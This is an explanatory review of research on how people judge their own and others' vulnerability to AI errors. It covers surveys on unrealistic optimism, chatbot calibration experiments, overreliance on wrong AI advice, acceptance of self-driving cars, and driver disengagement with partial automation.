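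The comparison with the average person in the world could overstate unrealistic optimism, because AI may really threaten people in other countries more than it threatens Poles. The comparison with a person in the respondent's own town is fairer, and its gap is only 1.2 points.

Muniak found no evidence that the gap varied with age, education or employment. In comments in Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, he concludes that unrealistic optimism is a general way of dealing with uncertain risks and does not depend on a person's circumstances. Another possibility is that respondents weren't estimating anything very specific. The sample included 298 people on retirement or disability pensions, most of whom presumably had no job to lose, yet employment status made no significant difference to the ratings. Some pensioners may have been thinking of their children's jobs, but the result would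 be much the same if people felt vaguely uneasy about AI and gave a similar number each time.

Muniak also argues that people who see AI as a problem for others will find it easier to put off preparing for it. That may be true, but none of the four questions was about what people had done to prepare.

*Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes a study that is asking people in the music industry how much AI threatens their own jobs and their colleagues' jobs, and asking undergraduates how much it threatens their own academic skills and their peers'. Each group considers one kind of harm and compares itself with similar people, which avoids both problems with the Polish questions. Early results pointed towards comparative optimism, but the researchers had not finished collecting data.

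### False messages made with AI

In research on third-person perception, people judge whom a message influences, which is closer to the risk of believing a wrong answer. In *The Third-Person Effect in Context of Generative AI's Effects and Regulations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that, as is usual in this research, they rated ChatGPT's negative effects on other users and on society above those on themselves. Users who had no clear purpose in using it were more prone to this bias. But the ratings covered negative effects in general, so users may have been thinking of false answers or of something else, such as cheating at school.

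In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, by contrast, Fu and Li (2026) concluded from 726 questionnaires that people recognise that misinformation made with AI easily influences them too. People who saw more influence, on themselves or on others, were more inclined to take corrective action against false content. Neither belief was significantly related to restrictive action.

*Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* draws on 90 interviews in 2024 with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain. Participants admitted that AI-made content could mislead them, but they saw other people as more vulnerable.

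This may reconcile Fu and Li's result with the others. As with the Danish and American students, the gap alone does not show how safe people feel. Someone who puts her own chance of falling for a fake at 60% and other people's at 70% is comparatively optimistic but still has good reason to be careful.

To protect themselves, the news users said they paid less attention to whether a picture looked real and more to who had published it, although they admitted that this vigilance was tiring and easily lapsed. Considering the source makes sense with news, because some outlets are more reliable than others, but it is much less help to a chatbot user deciding which of twenty answers to check, since all twenty come from the same source.

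Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, propose that people may be more modest about AI-made content than about other media because such content is hard to judge, and people who struggle to judge it notice their own weakness. They tested this on 497 users of the messaging app LINE in Taiwan. Each participant saw a false health message, either generated by OpenAI's model GPT-4 or adapted by the researchers from false messages that fact-checkers had collected. Participants then rated the message's influence on themselves and on the general public on seven-point scales, and Chen and Chiu subtracted the first rating from the second.

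The gap was smaller among participants who found the message more mentally demanding to judge. It was larger among those who scored higher on three other measures:

| Measure | Change in the gap, in standard deviations, when the measure rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Mental effort of judging the message | −0.30 |
| Confidence in one's ability to verify information | +0.24 |
| AI literacy | +0.22 |
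| Disposition to think critically | +0.18 |

All four measures are self-reported, so "AI literacy" here means what people believe they know and can do. The table therefore shows that people who feel competent see a larger gap between themselves and the public, while people who feel stretched see a smaller one.

Chen and Chiu's explanation is plausible, but their data do not establish it. They did not deliberately vary how hard the messages were, so they could only compare people who found the task difficult with people who didn't, and these people may differ in many other ways. The explanation also fits badly with their result for confusion, because participants who said the message had confused them showed a larger gap. Chen and Chiu suggest that confused people stay on their guard and assume that others in the same state will believe anything. They may be right, but they would still need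 to explain why mental effort makes people humble and confusion does the opposite. Their abstract also lists fear and anxiety among the emotions that widened the gap, but they found no significant effect of either in their analysis.

They also found that participants with a chronic disease showed a smaller gap when the false message was about treating disease. This is consistent with older research on health risks, in which experiencing a misfortune made people less optimistic about it.

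Chen and Chiu also tested whether participants could tell AI-written messages from human-written ones. Participants were right 53.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, but the researchers had aimed for messages whose authorship people could identify only about half the time. We can learn little from this result about who believes false claims, because all of the messages were false, and a reader can reject a miracle cure without knowing whether a person or a machine invented it. None of the study's hypotheses concerned whether people with a larger gap did better on the test, which we would need to know to call their sense of superiority a mistake.

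In a second stage, 378 people either read unrelated material about travel or took one of three short lessons, on how AI works, how to check facts, or how messages manipulate emotions. All three lessons narrowed the gap, by between 0.38 and 0.52 points, with no significant differences among them. But the lesson on emotional manipulation improved people's ability to identify the messages by 11.6 percentage points more than the lesson on how AI works, which suggests that people can lose some of their sense of superiority without gaining much skill.

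Third-person perception was useful in one way, because participants with a larger gap were less willing to forward the message unchanged and more willing to forward it with a warning. They seem to have wanted to protect people they thought were more gullible than themselves. But they would not necessarily check a message before believing it.

### Skill at using chatbots, and knowledge of how they fail

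Catching an AI error takes skill, so surveys that ask people to rate their own skill come closest to measuring their beliefs about their personal risk. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 people across the United States. On average, participants thought they were more capable than others of using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently, and expected to gain more from its good effects. Using ChatGPT critically presumably includes noticing when it is wrong, though participants could also have taken it to mean being sceptical of the technology as a whole.

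Chung and colleagues measured both how much people felt they knew about ChatGPT and how much they actually knew. The gap people saw between their own ability and others' varied with felt knowledge but not with actual knowledge. If people based their sense of superiority on real expertise, those who knew more should have seen a larger gap. Chen and Chiu's results point to the same conclusion, since their participants rated their own literacy.

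This makes it likely that some of these people overrate themselves, but does not prove it. Knowing facts about ChatGPT is different from being able to catch its errors. A tenancy lawyer who has no idea how a language model works may spot a false statement about eviction that a software engineer who can explain the model in detail would miss. The participants could also have been right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else.

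People who saw a larger gap between their own ability and other people's were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more likely to support programmes that teach people to use it. They may have thought that other people needed the teaching. If so, the people who most overrate their skill may be the hardest to persuade to attend.

Nearly all users who don't check a chatbot's answers probably know by now that chatbots invent things. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans about how generative AI fails. Drawing on reported incidents, they wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso to illustrate 12 kinds of failure. In one scenario, a user in a dispute with a neighbour asks about her rights, and Waso cites a non-existent law that lets her move her fence by two feet. In another,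 she asks for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and the recipe includes a cereal that contains nuts.

Li and colleagues examined which failures people were aware of, how likely they thought each one was, and who they thought should deal with the risks. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers' misuse of other people's data. Li and colleagues cite a consistent finding from a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for misinformation and unhelpful answers.

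So the general belief that AI makes mistakes seems to be common, and few people will learn anything from a warning that repeats it. But knowing that chatbots invent laws is much easier than recognising an invented law. People who read the scenario are told that the law doesn't exist, whereas a real user sees only a confidently worded sentence about fences and would have to look the law up to discover that anything was wrong.

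People can also overlook a personal risk because they have never thought of it, without judging themselves safer than others. Li and colleagues describe a study by Oppenlaender and colleagues of people's views on systems that turn text into pictures. People generally knew about the risks to society, such as job losses, but were oblivious to risks to individual users, such as legal trouble over copyright. Telling them about those risks might be enough.

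Knowing more about AI may even increase both people's belief that it is risky and their feeling that they are personally safe. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. Chung and colleagues' results suggest that, if these people also felt well informed, they would have rated themselves further above other users. They might then warn others about chatbots but seldom check a chatbot's answers themselves.

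### Drivers who think they are better than the car

People also compare their own driving with that of self-driving cars. Advocates of these cars often promise that they will be safer than human drivers, meaning the average human driver. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, pointed out that this promise will not impress people who think they drive much better than average. In his online survey of American drivers, most participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed their own driving was before they would feel reasonably safe in one or buy one. Most also set this standard for allowing such cars on public roads.

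Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured people's belief that they drive more safely than others in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. In the first, 1,745 Americans estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% of participants said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

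The 66% estimate is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The scale began at zero, so respondents could not rate themselves worse than average, and most drivers may really be better than the mean. Shariff and colleagues therefore used a ranking in their second study, as Svenson had. They asked 896 Americans to estimate the percentage of American drivers who were less safe than themselves. The mean answer was 72% and the median was 76%, whereas accurate answers would have averaged about 50%.

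A driver who puts his own safety at the 76th percentile will see a self-driving car at the 60th as less safe than he is. If he is actually at the 50th, he turns down a safer ride, which is underreliance. Many such decisions could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute RAND that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

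In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from a self-driving car. The third study, with 1,925 online workers, tested whether a more modest view of their own driving would make people more willing to ride in one. About half of the workers read an explanation of the better-than-average effect that included driving as an example. All of them then ranked their own safety as drivers and stated the minimum safety they would accept from either a human driver or a self-driving car.

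The explanation lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for a human driver, but had no significant effect on the one they set for a self-driving car. Some participants may have lowered their rating only because the explanation made a high one embarrassing, but that would not easily explain why they also lowered their standard for human drivers.

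In Shariff and colleagues' regression for the second study, participants who placed themselves in the safer half of drivers had 86% lower odds than other participants of accepting a human driver who was safer than only half of drivers. Their odds of accepting a self-driving car of the same standard were 42% lower. Participants' opinions of their own driving were less strongly related to their acceptance of the self-driving car than to their acceptance of the human driver.

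Self-regard therefore cannot be the only reason people hold self-driving cars to a high standard. Shariff and colleagues point to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a human. In the third study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be at the 79th percentile but accepted a human driver at the 68th.

*Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred less vehicle automation for themselves than for others, both in a representative sample of 580 Americans and in a replication with 193. According to *We Think We’re Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about this research, half of the participants chose a level of automation for themselves and half chose one for other people, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average choice for oneself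 was level 2, at which the car can keep its lane and its distance while the driver stays ready to intervene. For others it was level 3, at which the car also monitors the road. In a further experiment, 803 people rated their preference for fully automated cars at 40 out of 100 for themselves and 52 for others.

The researchers attribute the difference to drivers' belief that they are better than the automation, and about 77% of participants rated themselves above automated vehicles. Enjoyment of driving is another possible reason, since automating only other people's cars would make the roads safer for drivers who want to keep driving, but it is unlikely to explain much. In a 2017 Pew Research Center poll that Shariff and colleagues cite, only 9% of people unwilling to ride in a self-driving car gave enjoyment of driving as a reason, while 42% mentioned a lack of trust.

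### Feeling better than the machine, and feeling able to catch its errors

These results don't carry straight over to chatbots, because overrating oneself can lead to the opposite error there. A driver who thinks he is better than the car uses its automation less, and so rejects good output. A chatbot user who thinks she is good at catching errors has a reason to check less, and perhaps also to use the chatbot more because its mistakes don't worry her, so she ends up accepting bad output.

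The second kind of confidence can lead a user to skip checks that would save her time. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 10% of answers are wrong, a missed error wastes an eight-hour working day, and a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of the errors she didn't notice while reading. If she believes she notices nine errors in ten, she expects to miss errors in only 1% of answers. She then expects a check to save an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 480 minutes, or just under four minutes, which is less than the check takes. If she actually notices only three in ten, she misses errors in 7% of answers, and a check would save about 27 minutes. She weighs the time sensibly but overestimates how many errors she notices.

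One person can hold both beliefs. She might write her own speeches because she thinks she writes better than a chatbot, but let it do her research because she thinks she would notice anything false. If she became more modest about both abilities, she might let the chatbot write her speeches and start checking its research. A researcher who measured only how much she used AI would conclude that modesty had made her more reliant on it, and would miss that she had also begun to use it more carefully.

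Choosing Level 2 automation involves both beliefs. A driver who chooses it because he trusts himself more than the car must then supervise the car. He will be safer than with a higher level of automation only if he actually notices when the car makes a mistake.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have asked AI users to estimate their own and other people's chance of being misled by an AI error, and then compared both estimates with the users' behavior. Existing surveys each cover part of this. Muniak used a suitable probability scale but asked about harm of any kind. Chung and colleagues asked about skill and tested people's knowledge, but did not give them wrong answers to catch. Chen and Chiu measured both the gap between self and others and performance on a task, but the task was to identify the writer.

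As a result, nobody can yet say how much of the gap in these surveys comes from people misjudging their own risk and how much comes from misjudging other people's.

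## Laboratory tests of how well people judge AI answers and their own work with AI

Unlike most surveys, laboratory experiments give researchers a measured result to compare with each belief. Researchers give people questions with known answers, let them use an AI system, ask how well they or the system did, and then mark the work. If people expect 17 right answers out of 20 and get 13, they show absolute optimism.

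The mistake could still be about how often the AI errs or about how many of its errors the user misses, which are the two parts of the formula for undetected errors.

### Judging whether an answer is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a chatbot's explanation if its answer is right. They recruited 301 Americans online and gave each 40 questions with an AI system's answers. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

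Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and used the one for the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

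They scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. *Calibration error* is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If a person is 90% confident in a batch of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that batch is 30 percentage points. *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

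In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model and questions | Answers correct | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People's calibration error was much larger than the models', mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong.

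The overestimate depends partly on how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They selected questions spread roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so participants saw many more low-confidence answers than an ordinary set of questions would produce. Someone who knew exactly how accurate GPT-3.5 was on the full set would have been too optimistic about the selected questions. The AUC is less affected by this selection because it does not depend on the share of correct answers.

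The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's confidence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found something similar with only 28 people, who tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

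The wording of an explanation also strongly affected people's estimates. Estimates were lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". In the experiment, this wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates from cases where the two happened to agree. These estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

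No participants used a chatbot with matched wording, so the result is a forecast of what such wording would do. After estimating the AI's accuracy on a multiple-choice question, participants also gave their own answer. In the matched subset, they judged the AI better, but their own answers were no more accurate than before. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know what to replace it with. Outside the laboratory they could have looked it up, and knowing which answers to check would have helped.

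Wording matched to a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that models' confidence usually separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. In one example from the paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were also overconfident about which tasks they could solve.

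What people have heard about a model also affects how they judge it, even after they have used it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, oversold a model to some users and undersold it to others. Using the model brought the two groups' opinions closer together but did not close the gap. Changes in opinion depended on whether the model had met users' expectations and on how confident they felt working with it. Task performance did not predict these changes.

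### Judging one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with a ChatGPT window beside each one. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem but could choose their own answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved and how many the AI would have solved alone. The study compared them with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study and solved 9.45 on average.

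Participants may have had little reason to think hard about their estimates, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with 452 people and promised a bonus of 50 pence for an estimate close to the true score. This time they recruited their own comparison group, with 245 participants using ChatGPT and 207 working alone.

| What people estimated | Estimate (out of 20) | Actual score | Overestimate |
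|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with AI, first study | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Score of the AI alone, first study | 17.7 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Own score with AI, second study | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Own score without AI, second study | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

In the first study, AI users scored about three and a half points more than the comparison group and overestimated their own score by about the same amount. Fernandes and colleagues round these figures to a gain of three points and an overestimate of four.

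The bonus did not eliminate the optimism, but the second study gives little reason to attribute it to AI, because people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. AI users were also no worse at telling which of their answers were right. The AUC of their confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.61 without AI.

The AI users made fewer mistakes than people who worked alone, but underestimated the number by a larger proportion. They made 6.7 mistakes on average and believed they had made 2.9, or 43% of the true number. People who worked alone made 10.3 and believed they had made 6.4, or 62%.

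AI also changed who was optimistic. In the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves more than people who do well. Fernandes and colleagues modelled this by giving each person a skill level *θ*:

**expected share of problems solved = Φ(*θ*)**

**share the person believes she solved = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)**

Here Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive *b* means people in general overestimate themselves. If *σ* is above 1, their estimates follow their skill only loosely, so the weakest overestimate the most. Without AI, *σ* was 1.78 in the older sample and 1.53 in the second study. With AI it was 1.01 and 1.13, which the researchers could not distinguish from 1, probably because many participants handed in the same chatbot's answers. In the first study, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting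 in the question and accepting the reply.

People who said they understood AI better judged themselves less accurately. Self-rated technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, but its correlation with people's actual scores was close to zero. It accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had weaker correlations with overestimation, and most were not significant.

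Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI systems. A simpler explanation is that people who rate themselves highly on a questionnaire also rate themselves highly on a test. Chung and colleagues' results for felt and actual knowledge of ChatGPT fit this explanation.

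People sometimes underrate themselves after working with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a later six-question test, and on average every group underestimated it, by between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The group that had practised with only AI as an aid underestimated its score by 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for the group that had practised without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

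### Deciding whether one knows enough to answer

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' test had to choose an answer, but in ordinary life people can also admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the choice of whether to admit not knowing in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All participants could decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI model.

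The researchers picked these questions so that the advice would be wrong. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. After the first experiment, participants saw answers the model had given earlier instead of querying it live. Three stronger models all got the question about the car a character drives wrong, but they were often right on the others.

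In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the final experiment, the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
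| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The largest fall in "I don't know" responses, from 44% to 3%, was in experiment 1b. Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups of the last three experiments. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose in the unpaid groups from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

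The AI's advice was almost always wrong, so the fall in accuracy mainly shows how many people followed it, not how AI affects accuracy in general. The fall also shows that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. If participants had used it only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, about 28% of their answers would still have been correct, so some must have given up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

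If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, unpaid participants without AI were well calibrated on average, with a confidence of 30 and 28% of answers correct. With AI, confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar rise in confidence on questions people had been unsure about. Their confidence went from 21% to 76% after they talked to an AI assistant, but only 47% of their answers were correct.

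Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their results could also occur if people mistakenly believed the advice and their threshold stayed the same. Under the payment rule, someone with a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents by answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. A participant who is 76% sure should therefore answer, even if her threshold hasn't changed. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they cannot yet tell these explanations apart.

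Paying people made them somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of six questions when paid, compared with 5.3 when unpaid, and more of their answers were correct. But with AI available, they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. The payments were tiny, so larger ones might have more effect.

### Judging how much one uses AI, and what it saves

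A user's risk over a month depends on both how many AI answers she accepts and how risky each one is. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found signs that people underestimate how much they use AI. Their three studies, with 2,691 participants, used simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message.

In the first study, some people said whether they would do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. Others did the tasks with a chatbot available on the page and used it for 47%. For easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. If a user expected to use AI for 33% of tasks but used it for 47%, she would underestimate her exposure to AI errors by about 30%, even if she knew exactly how likely each answer was to be wrong.

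This comparison is weaker than it looks. People said which method they would prefer, which is not quite a prediction of what they would do, and different people did the tasks. Some people who would never open a separate website to add two numbers may also have used the chatbot because it was directly below the answer box. Yu and colleagues counted a single message as use, though some participants were only curious or wanted to check an answer they already had.

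The second study, on task times, gives better evidence. One group of 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, and 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o.

| Way of working | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People knew roughly how long the tasks would take them alone but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than they expected the whole task to take with AI. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. They expected smaller savings from human help, predicting that another participant, described as highly intelligent, would save them only about 11 seconds.

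Experience with AI did not correct the mistake. In the third study, 592 people could choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had just been told to use AI on two other tasks used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the earlier tasks alone. The group that had used AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this within a single session, so the effect may only be a short-lived habit.

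All of these tasks take under five minutes, and AI can save far more time on longer ones. The belief that AI saves time still matters for checking, because a person who thinks it has saved her a minute may feel that she has time to check its answer, or that checking would waste the time she gained. Yu and colleagues did not test which of these reactions people have.

### Is the mistake about the AI or about oneself?

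Most of these results suggest that people misjudge the AI. Yu and colleagues' participants estimated their own speed correctly but misjudged the AI's. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants became overconfident only when they had AI advice. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had modest expectations of themselves, typically predicting that they would get between 30% and 45% of similar exam questions right, depending on the subject. Earlier research had found that people without special knowledge get about 35%. Yet the participants overrated the AI's answers, and those who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging those answers.

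Fernandes and colleagues' first study fits this pattern. On average, participants estimated their own score at 16.5 and the score the AI would get alone at 17.7. Users who expect to catch the AI's mistakes should expect to outscore it, so participants seem to have thought that there were few errors to catch. The AI's average is a little unreliable, because the spread of the estimates shows that some people entered numbers above 20. But participants also rated the AI slightly above themselves in the two performance groups with no sign of this problem.

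In terms of the formula at the start, people in these experiments underestimated the error rate. They may also have underestimated their chance of missing an error, but that is harder to say because nobody asked them. A user who finds nothing wrong with a false answer will rate it as probably right, even if she has no opinion about how good she is at catching errors.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and the advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. Users may therefore become more confident in their own ability because of the help they received, and that confidence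 would be a poor guide to how well they can work without the help or judge its quality.

People who learn to judge their own performance more accurately do not always rely on AI more appropriately. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. After a tutorial, those who had underrated themselves judged their performance more accurately, but they relied on the AI less appropriately and did worse.

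These experiments provide little evidence about comparative optimism, because few of them ask participants about other users. Fernandes and colleagues did ask, and after the test, participants in their first study placed their own performance at the 69th percentile on average, instead of about the 50th. But people who have just watched ChatGPT solve hard problems may forget, or may not know, that everyone else had ChatGPT too. In that case, the high rankings would reflect egocentrism and wouldn't require a belief that other people are more gullible. Fernandes and colleagues also asked about performance, not about being misled, so the rankings don't show whether people expect others to miss AI errors more often than they do themselves.

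### Do tests full of errors exaggerate the problem?

An AI system that is wrong half the time, or nearly always, is unlike the chatbots most people use. Suppose a user has learned from experience that about 90% of the answers she gets are right, so she gives every answer a confidence of 90%. She is well calibrated in her daily life. If she does the same in an experiment where 10% of the answers are right, she will look overconfident by 80 percentage points, only because the researchers chose different questions.

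This is a strong objection to the size of the gap in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, and it partly applies to Steyvers and colleagues' calibration results. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears as much when the advice is usually right. The objection is weaker against Fernandes and colleagues, who took their problems from an older study and did not select them to make ChatGPT fail. But their figures also depend on the model. GPT-4o solved 68% of the problems. A current model would probably solve nearly all of them, and a user who still expected to get 17 out of 20 would be too pessimistic.

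But good average calibration does not protect the user in the example, because she is equally confident in right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that their participants had only a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This weakness would therefore be a problem in ordinary use too, though it would cause harm less often. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and people may do better in their own fields.

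Colombatto and colleagues' first study is closer to ordinary use, because the task was familiar and the advice was mostly good. They removed one important step from each AI-written plan and let 200 people choose whether to see the advice. Of the people who declined it, 30% included the missing step in their own plans, compared with only 15% of those who took it. How confident people were in themselves or in the AI made no difference to whether they included the step. Because people chose whether to see the advice, those who declined may have been better planners to begin with. The advice also clearly helped in other ways, as plans made with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it.

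Tests with many wrong AI answers could make overreliance look smaller than it is. When wrong answers are rare, people may stop looking for them and so accept a larger share of them. A participant who sees several odd answers in ten minutes has a reason to become suspicious, while an office worker whose last fifty AI answers were fine does not. A fair test would give the same people the same wrong answers and vary only the number of right answers in between.

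## Records and interviews from real use

Researchers can look for automation complacency outside the laboratory by filming drivers in cars that steer and brake by themselves but need supervision. For chatbots, the evidence in this section comes from interviews and from mistakes that courts have discovered.

### Drivers who supervise a car

Cars at Level 2 on the scale described earlier have *partial automation*, which handles many ordinary road features poorly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, surveyed around 600 people who regularly used one of three such systems. IIHS reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of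 Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

Many of the drivers also had to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. A driver who knows this can happen may still feel safe, either because he thinks it is very rare or because he expects to react in time. Every sudden takeover that ends well supports the second belief, and drivers already tend to rate their skill highly. Either belief would make a driver comfortable, so the survey results don't show which one a driver holds.

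This comfort was more than four times as common among Super Cruise users as among ProPILOT Assist users, a gap that a flattering view of one's own driving can't easily explain. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the two groups of owners also differed in age and sex, which may account for part of the gap. A later IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, also suggests that design affects how closely people supervise the car.

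IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded volunteers driving on the road. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes ten who drove a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, which IIHS calculated after finding errors in its video coding.

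Some drivers are distracted from the start, rather than becoming more distracted with experience. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a four-week study of 29 volunteers, also with Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when they drove unassisted. The abstract of the study's paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, divides them into three groups. Two groups of ten became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. IIHS had recruited only frequent highway drivers for that group, so they may have got used to the system within days.

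In a second study from 2024, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. If the system did not detect their hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, then sounded a series of alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half of these came when they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. Only 72 reminders escalated to alarms, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

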